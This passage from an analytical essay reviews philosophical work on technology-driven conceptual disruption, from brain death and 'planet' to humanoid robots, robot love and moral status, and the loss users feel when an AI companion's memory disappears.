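They define conceptual disruption as an interruption in the normal functioning of a concept, a cluster of concepts or a whole conceptual scheme. This handles gaps better than the textbook's definition, "a challenge to the meaning of a concept", because in a gap there may be no particular concept whose meaning is in question. On the other hand, it is very broad. Even the discovery of a new species counts. Marchiori and Scharp deal with this by grading disruptions:

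- **Mild:** people know that they lack a concept, and can simply add one.
- **Moderate:** people are unsure what to say, but can make do with other concepts for a while. Before "privacy" was a concept, they could partly get by with dignity, liberty and confidentiality.
- **Severe:** there is no stopgap. Nobody could usefully describe a ventilated patient as both alive and dead.

They also replace "overlap" with "conflict". The concepts "brown" and "dog" overlap on every brown dog without causing a problem. A conflict exists when a known fact contradicts a principle built into a concept. Before ventilators, a person counted as dead if they were not breathing on their own, and as alive if their heart was beating. Some patients on ventilators met both conditions.

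On their account, experts resolved this conflict by redefining death as the loss of brain activity. Some patients with beating hearts now counted as dead, but their condition had no name, and the term "brain death" filled that gap. This would explain why Hopster had treated the case as an overlap and Löhr as a gap, since each was describing a different moment.

Van de Poel disputes the history, arguing that the Harvard committee behind "brain death" avoided redefining death and that any change to the concept was a side effect of its report. If he is right, Marchiori and Scharp's sequence does not fit their main example. It fits their other example, "planet", better. New telescopes revealed many objects like Pluto, which conflicted with the idea that there are only a few planets. Astronomers redefined "planet" to exclude these objects, then introduced "dwarf planet" for some of them.

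### Changing the subject

An older objection to almost all conceptual engineering is that it changes the subject. P. F. Strawson raised it against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to replace vague terms with exact definitions. Someone who asks about freedom doesn't get an answer if a philosopher redefines "freedom" first.

Hopster and colleagues answer him with the example of Pluto. They accept that astronomers changed the subject, but say the change was worthwhile because the new category was better for science. Van de Poel agrees that changing the subject is no objection if the aim is to have concepts that work.

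This reply works better for planets than for moral concepts. A family that asks whether a relative is dead wants an answer to that question, not to a more convenient one. A company that redefines "privacy" so that its own practices pass is likewise substituting a more convenient question. On van de Poel's reading, the Harvard committee largely avoided this problem because it settled how doctors should treat these patients, not the larger questions about life and death.

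### Repairing concepts and making them last

Hopster and Löhr edited a special issue on such questions with two colleagues in 2024. In their introduction, *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Conceptual Engineering* (Veluwenkamp, Hopster and colleagues, 2024), they present seven articles on topics including trust in blockchain and the changing concept of nature, and consider how conceptual engineering could improve the ethical design of technology.

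Van de Poel draws a rough procedure from published cases, which is to ask how people currently understand a concept, what its function is, how it is failing, and what new version would work better. He illustrates this with Herman Veluwenkamp's work on control in self-driving cars. People usually understand "control" as the ability to causally influence what happens. The concept's function is to reduce risk and let people assign responsibility, and causal influence over an autonomous car isn't enough for that. The proposed replacement is "meaningful human control", which roughly requires that the car respond to a person's reasons and that its behaviour be traceable to that person. Van de Poel suggests that people could then try out the new concept and adjust it.

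All of this work repairs concepts after technology has disrupted them. In *Undisruptable or stable concepts* (2024), Lundgren asks whether philosophers can design concepts that avoid disruption. He argues that they can, using one definition from the field of technology as a case study. One example is enough to show that it's possible, but a technical term is much easier to make stable than "death" or "responsibility". Stability can also have a drawback, since some vagueness lets people use a concept flexibly.

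Marchiori's later work, *Conceptual affordances* (2025), suggests another limit. It looks at everything a concept enables people to do, including things its designers never intended. Someone at a machine-learning conference may use "artificial intelligence" to talk precisely about algorithms, then use it in ordinary conversation to talk about humanoid robots or existential risk. Designers can influence such uses but can't fully control them, so even a definition with no counterexamples could have unwanted effects. If two concepts do the intended job equally well, Marchiori suggests comparing what else they make possible.

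### Do concepts matter that much?

In *What's Wrong With "Conceptual Amelioration"?*, Lidal Dror criticises attempts to make the world more just by improving concepts. Dror argues that ameliorators often have no plausible account of how their proposals would work in practice, that arguing over meanings risks distracting from arguments about justice, and that ameliorators overstate how much conceptual change matters for social change.

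The last point counts less against adaptation. Ameliorators hope that a new concept will help to change society, whereas in adaptation society has usually changed already and the concept has to be revised to fit. The first point applies more in some cases than in others. "Brain death" had an obvious route into use, through a medical committee and hospitals, but nobody has a comparable way to settle what "agent" means. The worry about distraction applies in full, because people could argue for years about whether AI systems are agents when they need to decide who pays for the damage.

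### Who may decide on a new concept

Astronomers voted on the definition of "planet", and Hopster and colleagues ask whether such decisions should be left to experts. Van de Poel's answer depends on whether the concept is *specific* or *generic*. A specific concept, such as brain death, has a limited function in a particular setting, and professionals can redesign it and have some authority to do so. A generic concept, such as freedom, nature or responsibility, has many functions in many settings.

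He gives four reasons why generic concepts are so hard to engineer, if it is possible at all:

- They have no single clear function to serve as a standard.
- They are so closely tied to other concepts that nobody can change one in isolation.
- Nobody controls how everyone else uses them.
- It is unclear who would have the authority to change them.

Van de Poel thinks governments are not a good solution to the last problem, because a government that redesigned "liberty" for its citizens would risk becoming authoritarian, and because disagreements about such concepts belong in politics. People can still try to change generic concepts indirectly. He reads Haslanger's work on "woman" as one such attempt, a social and political intervention that gets people to see gender differently.

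The distinction is one of degree, and professionals have limited authority even over specific concepts. Brain death, for example, was a medical concept, but patients and their families had at least as much at stake as doctors did.

Van de Poel's argument is awkward for ESDiT because its applicants, including him, promised new versions of core philosophical and moral concepts, most of which are generic. If he is right, the programme's members can propose new versions, but they can't expect to bring them into general use by design. He also concludes that disruptions of generic concepts are more worrying than others, because local repairs may not be enough, and asks whether society should sometimes restrict a technology to prevent them.

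## Humanoid robots and the boundaries of the human

"Human" is a generic concept in van de Poel's sense, so nobody can redesign it for everyone, but engineers can still challenge it. In 2020, Utrecht advertised a PhD post on what happens to the special moral standing people give to being human if machines also look and act human.

*Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm, Friedman and colleagues, 2023), the textbook's chapter on the subject, distinguishes stylised humanoid robots, such as Pepper, from those made to be as realistic as possible, such as Erica. People attribute human qualities to many things, including teddy bears, but this tendency is much stronger with a robot that combines a human appearance with human behaviour, even when people know it is a machine.

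Friedman, who took the PhD post, makes several arguments about what this does to people.

### How mistreating a robot can harm people

Friedman (2020), in *Human-robot moral relations*, argues that people can be the victims of their own behaviour towards robots. The University of Pretoria's philosophy department lists the paper as its own, so she probably wrote it before she came to Utrecht. The argument runs:

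1. People perceive social robots as conscious, whether or not they are.
2. People who treat these robots immorally may suffer moral harm themselves.
3. They are therefore both the agents and the actual patients of what they do. The robot is only a perceived patient.

This lets her discuss how people should treat robots without first settling whether a robot could be conscious. Kant similarly opposed cruelty to animals because of how it affects people's attitudes. Kate Darling has applied his reasoning to robots, as Loh and Loh (2023) explain in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*.

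The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is an empirical claim. People who kick a robot might become rougher with other people, or their behaviour towards people might not change, as seems to be the case for most players of violent video games. Calling the kicker a moral patient is also odd. Becoming callous makes the kicker morally worse, but the people the kicker later mistreats are more likely to be the ones who suffer.

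Friedman later drew a legal conclusion from this line of thought, arguing in 2023 that society should grant humanoid robots *negative rights*, or rights against interference such as violence or discrimination. Their purpose would be to protect people by keeping the abuse of humanlike robots from degrading society's morals. She presented this as more nuanced than simply accepting or rejecting robot rights.

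The argument supports some restriction on abusing robots, but it is less clear why that restriction should be a right. A government could ban the public torture of humanlike robots without granting them rights, much as it protects monuments. Such a ban seems compatible with the view of Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), who argue in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights.

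In *The Kant-inspired indirect argument for non-sentient robot rights*, Flattery (2023) concludes that supporters of the argument have some reason to resist making the robots they want to protect. If the danger comes from machines that invite humanlike treatment, companies could avoid much of it by building fewer such machines.

### Becoming human through other people

Friedman's second argument, from 2022, draws on Ubuntu philosophy, in which being "fully human" is a moral achievement that people reach through their relationships with others. She argues as follows:

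1. People become more fully human only through humane relations with other human beings, which involve equality, reciprocity and solidarity.
2. Nobody can have such relations with a present-day robot. It has no equal standing with its owner, it only simulates caring in return, and it has no feelings from which solidarity could grow.
3. So nobody becomes more fully human through a relationship with a robot.

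That conclusion is harmless on its own, since many harmless things, such as owning a bicycle, don't make people more fully human. But Friedman adds a premise from the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, that people have limited time for relationships. Time spent on a robot companion may therefore reduce the time spent with people. Since Ubuntu thinkers hold that everyone has an obligation to become more fully human, this would be a moral loss. Friedman is concerned with individual cases, such as a Texan in a 2019 documentary who tries to start a romance with a robot called Harmony. She considers the complete replacement of human company by robots a remote possibility.

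One objection is that robots can also bring people together. The robot Kaspar, for example, is meant to help autistic children open up to others. Friedman replies that Kaspar only teaches skills, and that the moral growth still happens between people. This is consistent with her argument, but it means that a lot depends on how people use a robot. Kaspar's developers worry that some children might find the robot more comfortable than people and withdraw further.

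Another difficulty is that the first premise mentions *human beings*, so it seems to exclude any robot, however capable. Yet Friedman limits her conclusion to current robots and leaves open the status of more advanced ones. A defender of the argument would have to say whether "human" refers here to a species or to a set of capacities. Friedman also starts from Ubuntu without defending it, so her conclusion will persuade only people who accept the premise about relationships.

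Still, the argument suggests an answer to the question behind the PhD. If being fully human consists in how people treat each other, a machine does not threaten it merely by looking and acting human.

### Beyond classification

Friedman (2025) takes a different approach in *Artefacts of Change*, published a week after the thesis. Robot ethicists, she writes, have mostly argued about whether a robot is a tool, a person, or a moral or legal subject. Some look at the robot's properties, such as consciousness, some at how people relate to it, and some at both. These debates are about how people should treat robots, and they explain little about how robots change people's relations with everything else.

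For that she uses postphenomenology, a philosophical approach to how technologies shape people's experience of the world. Glasses, for example, become part of how the wearer sees. A humanoid robot prompts people to relate to it as if it were human, even though they know it is a machine. She examines the effects of this in three kinds of relationship.

The first is people's relationship with technology. People normally regard machines as tools, and the duty not to smash one is a duty to its owner. Someone who feels they ought to be kind to a robot has begun to treat it as an end in itself. If lawmakers did the same, the change could spread to other technologies. Friedman is describing a possible shift in norms, and the feeling doesn't by itself show that people owe the robot anything.

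People might spend less time with each other, especially if they can customise a robot to be their "perfect" partner and come to think of a relationship as a way to get what they want. They might also lose moral skills, a loss that the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling". People learn patience by putting up with each other's faults, so a robot partner that meets every need would give them little practice at it.

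Friedman's real-life evidence for the first effect comes from Japan, where some *otaku*, fans absorbed in fantasy worlds, prefer virtual girlfriends to human partners. One man married a hologram in 2018. Neither example involves a humanoid robot. The account she quotes also mentions twenty years of economic stagnation, so the virtual girlfriends may be more a result of social withdrawal than a cause of it.

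The last relationship is with oneself. Aristotle called humans political animals, but the robot Sophia has appeared at a UN meeting and at the Munich Security Conference. Few people would conclude from this that Sophia is human. They are more likely to look for another quality that sets humans apart, such as morality, and then for a different one when a machine seems to have that too.

People might also start to see themselves as machines, which the researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra calls "robotomorphy". Something similar happened when scientists studied rats and applied their findings to humans. The risk seems more plausible because the robot makers David Hanson and Hiroshi Ishiguro say they build humanoids partly to learn what it means to be human.

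However, uniqueness differs from moral standing. If a robot could give speeches and tell jokes, people could still suffer, love and make plans, and their claims on each other would be as strong as before. Humanoid robots threaten the special standing of humans only if that standing depends on nobody else having the same abilities. Friedman shows only why people might *feel* less special.

She doesn't judge whether these changes are good or bad overall. Being kind to robots may just reflect a kind disposition, and she thinks there is still time to consider the risks. Litwack (2025) goes further and wants a moratorium on hyperrealistic robots until there has been public discussion, on the grounds that they blur people's ideas of mind and personhood.

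Friedman's case for acting early depends partly on her description of present humanoid robots as "fairly rudimentary". She supports this description with a 2020 book and a 2022 article about Tesla's robot, which were already old when the paper came out. It may still be fair for faces and movement, but it no longer fits conversation. AI systems now converse far better than the chatbots of 2020, and a company can put one into a robot. People can already talk to these systems on their phones, so much of the time for acting early on that part of the technology has passed.

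### Control and love

Sven Nyholm, Friedman's supervisor, asks whether people should want complete control over humanoid robots. He points out that the value of control depends on its kind, whereas writers on AI safety usually assume that more control is better. Self-control is a virtue, but it is wrong to want complete control over another person. He argues that wanting complete control over a robot becomes more problematic, at least symbolically, the more the robot resembles a person, because the relationship represents one that would be wrong between people.

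This argument doesn't require the robot to have interests, but that also limits the argument's force, because bad symbolism is a weak reason to give up control of a machine that could hurt someone. The easier solution is to avoid giving a human form to machines that people need to control tightly.

Nyholm and Lily Frank began writing about robots and love before ESDiT started. David Levy had suggested in 2007 that robots could be satisfying partners, even better than people, because buyers could customise them. On a behaviourist view, a robot loves if it acts exactly like a loving partner. Nyholm and Frank think that what goes on inside the robot matters too. One common understanding is that love involves a freely chosen commitment. Present robots can't make free choices, so they can't love in this sense. Dylan Evans argues that this matters because people want a partner who could leave but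 chooses to stay, and a robot that is unable to leave can't satisfy that wish.

A behaviourist could answer that people know about each other's love only from behaviour. But behaviour is better evidence in the human case, because people have similar bodies and brains, and nobody has designed a human partner to give the impression of love. The appeal to free choice is easier to challenge, because many people would say that they didn't choose whom they love, and philosophers disagree about whether humans have free will. Nyholm and Frank would do better to rely on the robot's lack of feelings and intentions, which doesn't depend on that dispute.

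Hopster and Löhr treat the debate as a case of conceptual overlap, in which people can interpret the same relationship in two competing ways. They expect the choice between these interpretations to affect social and legal questions, such as whether someone can register a partnership with a robot or whether an affair with one counts as adultery. They also expect robot companies to favour the behaviourist view, because it would let them sell their products as capable of real love.

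Hopster and Löhr write that conceptual engineers might follow Nyholm and Frank in favouring a behaviourist understanding of love, but this is almost certainly a slip. In the paragraph before, they attribute the intention-centred view to Nyholm and Frank and quote their warning that a robot could be a "poor substitute" for a fuller relationship. In a footnote to the sentence, Hopster and Löhr say only that this debate is about a future disruption, which doesn't explain the reversal. In *Artefacts of Change*, Friedman also presents Nyholm and Frank as denying that robots can make the commitment love requires.

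The label "overlap" doesn't fit perfectly either, because love is one concept with two conceptions. "Partner" and "product" would be a clearer case of overlap.

People could also introduce a new concept instead of choosing between the old ones. Hornsby's (2025) University of Leeds thesis, *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, does this for friendship. She argues that existing robots fail two necessary conditions, mutual love and mutual recognition, but that some relationships with them are "quasi-friendships", which appear to be friendships but are not. This at least gives people a way to talk about the attachment without dismissing it or pretending the robot returns it.

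### One technology, three kinds of disruption

In the textbook, Hopster and colleagues use social robots to illustrate all three kinds of conceptual disruption. People perceive these robots as alive in some sense while knowing that they aren't. This is a conceptual overlap, because both "animate" and "inanimate" seem to apply.

The standard example of a moral agent is a person who can reflect on what to do, and the standard example of a moral patient that isn't an agent is an animal that can feel. An intelligent machine resembles neither very closely, so it may not fit either category. If it deserves some moral consideration, people may need a new kind of moral status, or degrees of status.

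The misalignment comes from Bryson's warning about treating robots as moral patients. Bryson thinks that extending the concept to robots could damage the economy and people's ability to govern themselves, even though "patient" may seem a natural word for a robot that cries out when someone hits it. In *Patiency is not a virtue*, Bryson (2018) argues that nobody can discover whether robots are moral patients, because societies make both the machines and the ethical systems that apply to them, so the question is what people *should* make. She assumes that ethics is the behaviour that maintains a society, and concludes that people could build AI systems as moral patients but shouldn't.

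David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh take a relational view, in which a robot's moral status depends more on how people relate to it than on what is inside it. Loh and Loh explain that, for Gunkel, the question is mainly about "us" and whom people include in that word. Like Bryson, he therefore does not expect an examination of the robot to settle the matter. But Bryson wants people to decide in advance, by controlling what they build, while the relational view gives moral weight to the attachments people actually form.

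The relational view takes those attachments seriously, but relationships can be unjust. Slave owners related to enslaved people as property, and the obvious criticism is that they were wrong about the people they enslaved. That criticism is hard to make if status comes entirely from the relationship. Bryson's view has a similar problem, because a society can maintain itself while treating some of its members terribly. If a robot could suffer, its suffering would seem to matter regardless of how people felt about it or how inconvenient it was for society.

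The choice between "gap" and "misalignment" therefore depends on a moral judgement. People who think robots deserve some consideration will see a gap in the existing categories, and those who agree with Bryson will see a concept that others are misusing. The typology helps to show what they disagree about, but it can't settle who is right.

### AI without a human body

Most of this debate carries over to AI systems without bodies. Nyholm and colleagues note that people anthropomorphise chatbots because chatbots talk. In their best-known example, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine declared that the company's language model LaMDA was a sentient person who should have rights. Critics took this as evidence that such systems can mislead people. LaMDA had no face or voice of its own, so people can evidently worry about a machine's welfare even when it doesn't look human.

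Questions about moral agency also arise for AI systems without bodies. Joris Graff, whose Utrecht thesis defence was set for 6 March 2026, looked at AI systems that help with decisions about job applications, fraud and health care. He questions whether the kind of AI systems that companies now develop can weigh values and interests against each other, according to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*.

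Friedman's arguments apply to chatbots to different degrees. Her worries about crowding out and deskilling apply directly, because a chatbot can take up time that someone would have spent with friends, and it can be endlessly patient. A right to freedom from violence makes little sense for a chatbot, although her reasoning about moral harm could extend to verbal cruelty. The idea that people will see themselves as machines also changes, because a chatbot has no body, so people compare themselves with it in how they think and speak.

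4TU.Ethics' *The Day the Companion Disappeared*, a blog post from 9 November 2026, is about a harm that Friedman doesn't discuss. The illustration credit reads "Aixa Alfonzo / After.AI", so Alfonzo is probably the author and After.AI the affiliation, which would make this a view from outside the ESDiT universities. The post describes someone who talks to an AI companion every night. The companion remembers that their mother was in hospital and asks how the interview went. One morning the voice sounds the same, but the shared history is gone. The post also cites a 2026 Pew survey in which one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

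Alfonzo argues that the user suffers a real loss when a company changes or ends such a relationship, and that the law should have a name for it. In the programme's terms, the lack of a name is a conceptual gap, because "bereavement" implies that someone has died and "loss of service" leaves out what the user cared about. The example also suggests that memory can matter more to people than a body, since the user felt that the companion had gone even though its voice stayed the same.

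Like Friedman's first argument, this one is about harm to people, so it applies even if the companion feels nothing. Lawmakers could therefore require companies to warn users before a major change and let them keep a copy of their conversations, without deciding whether an AI companion is a moral patient. The argument doesn't establish that companies should have to keep every companion running forever, which could be expensive and might prolong an unhealthy attachment.
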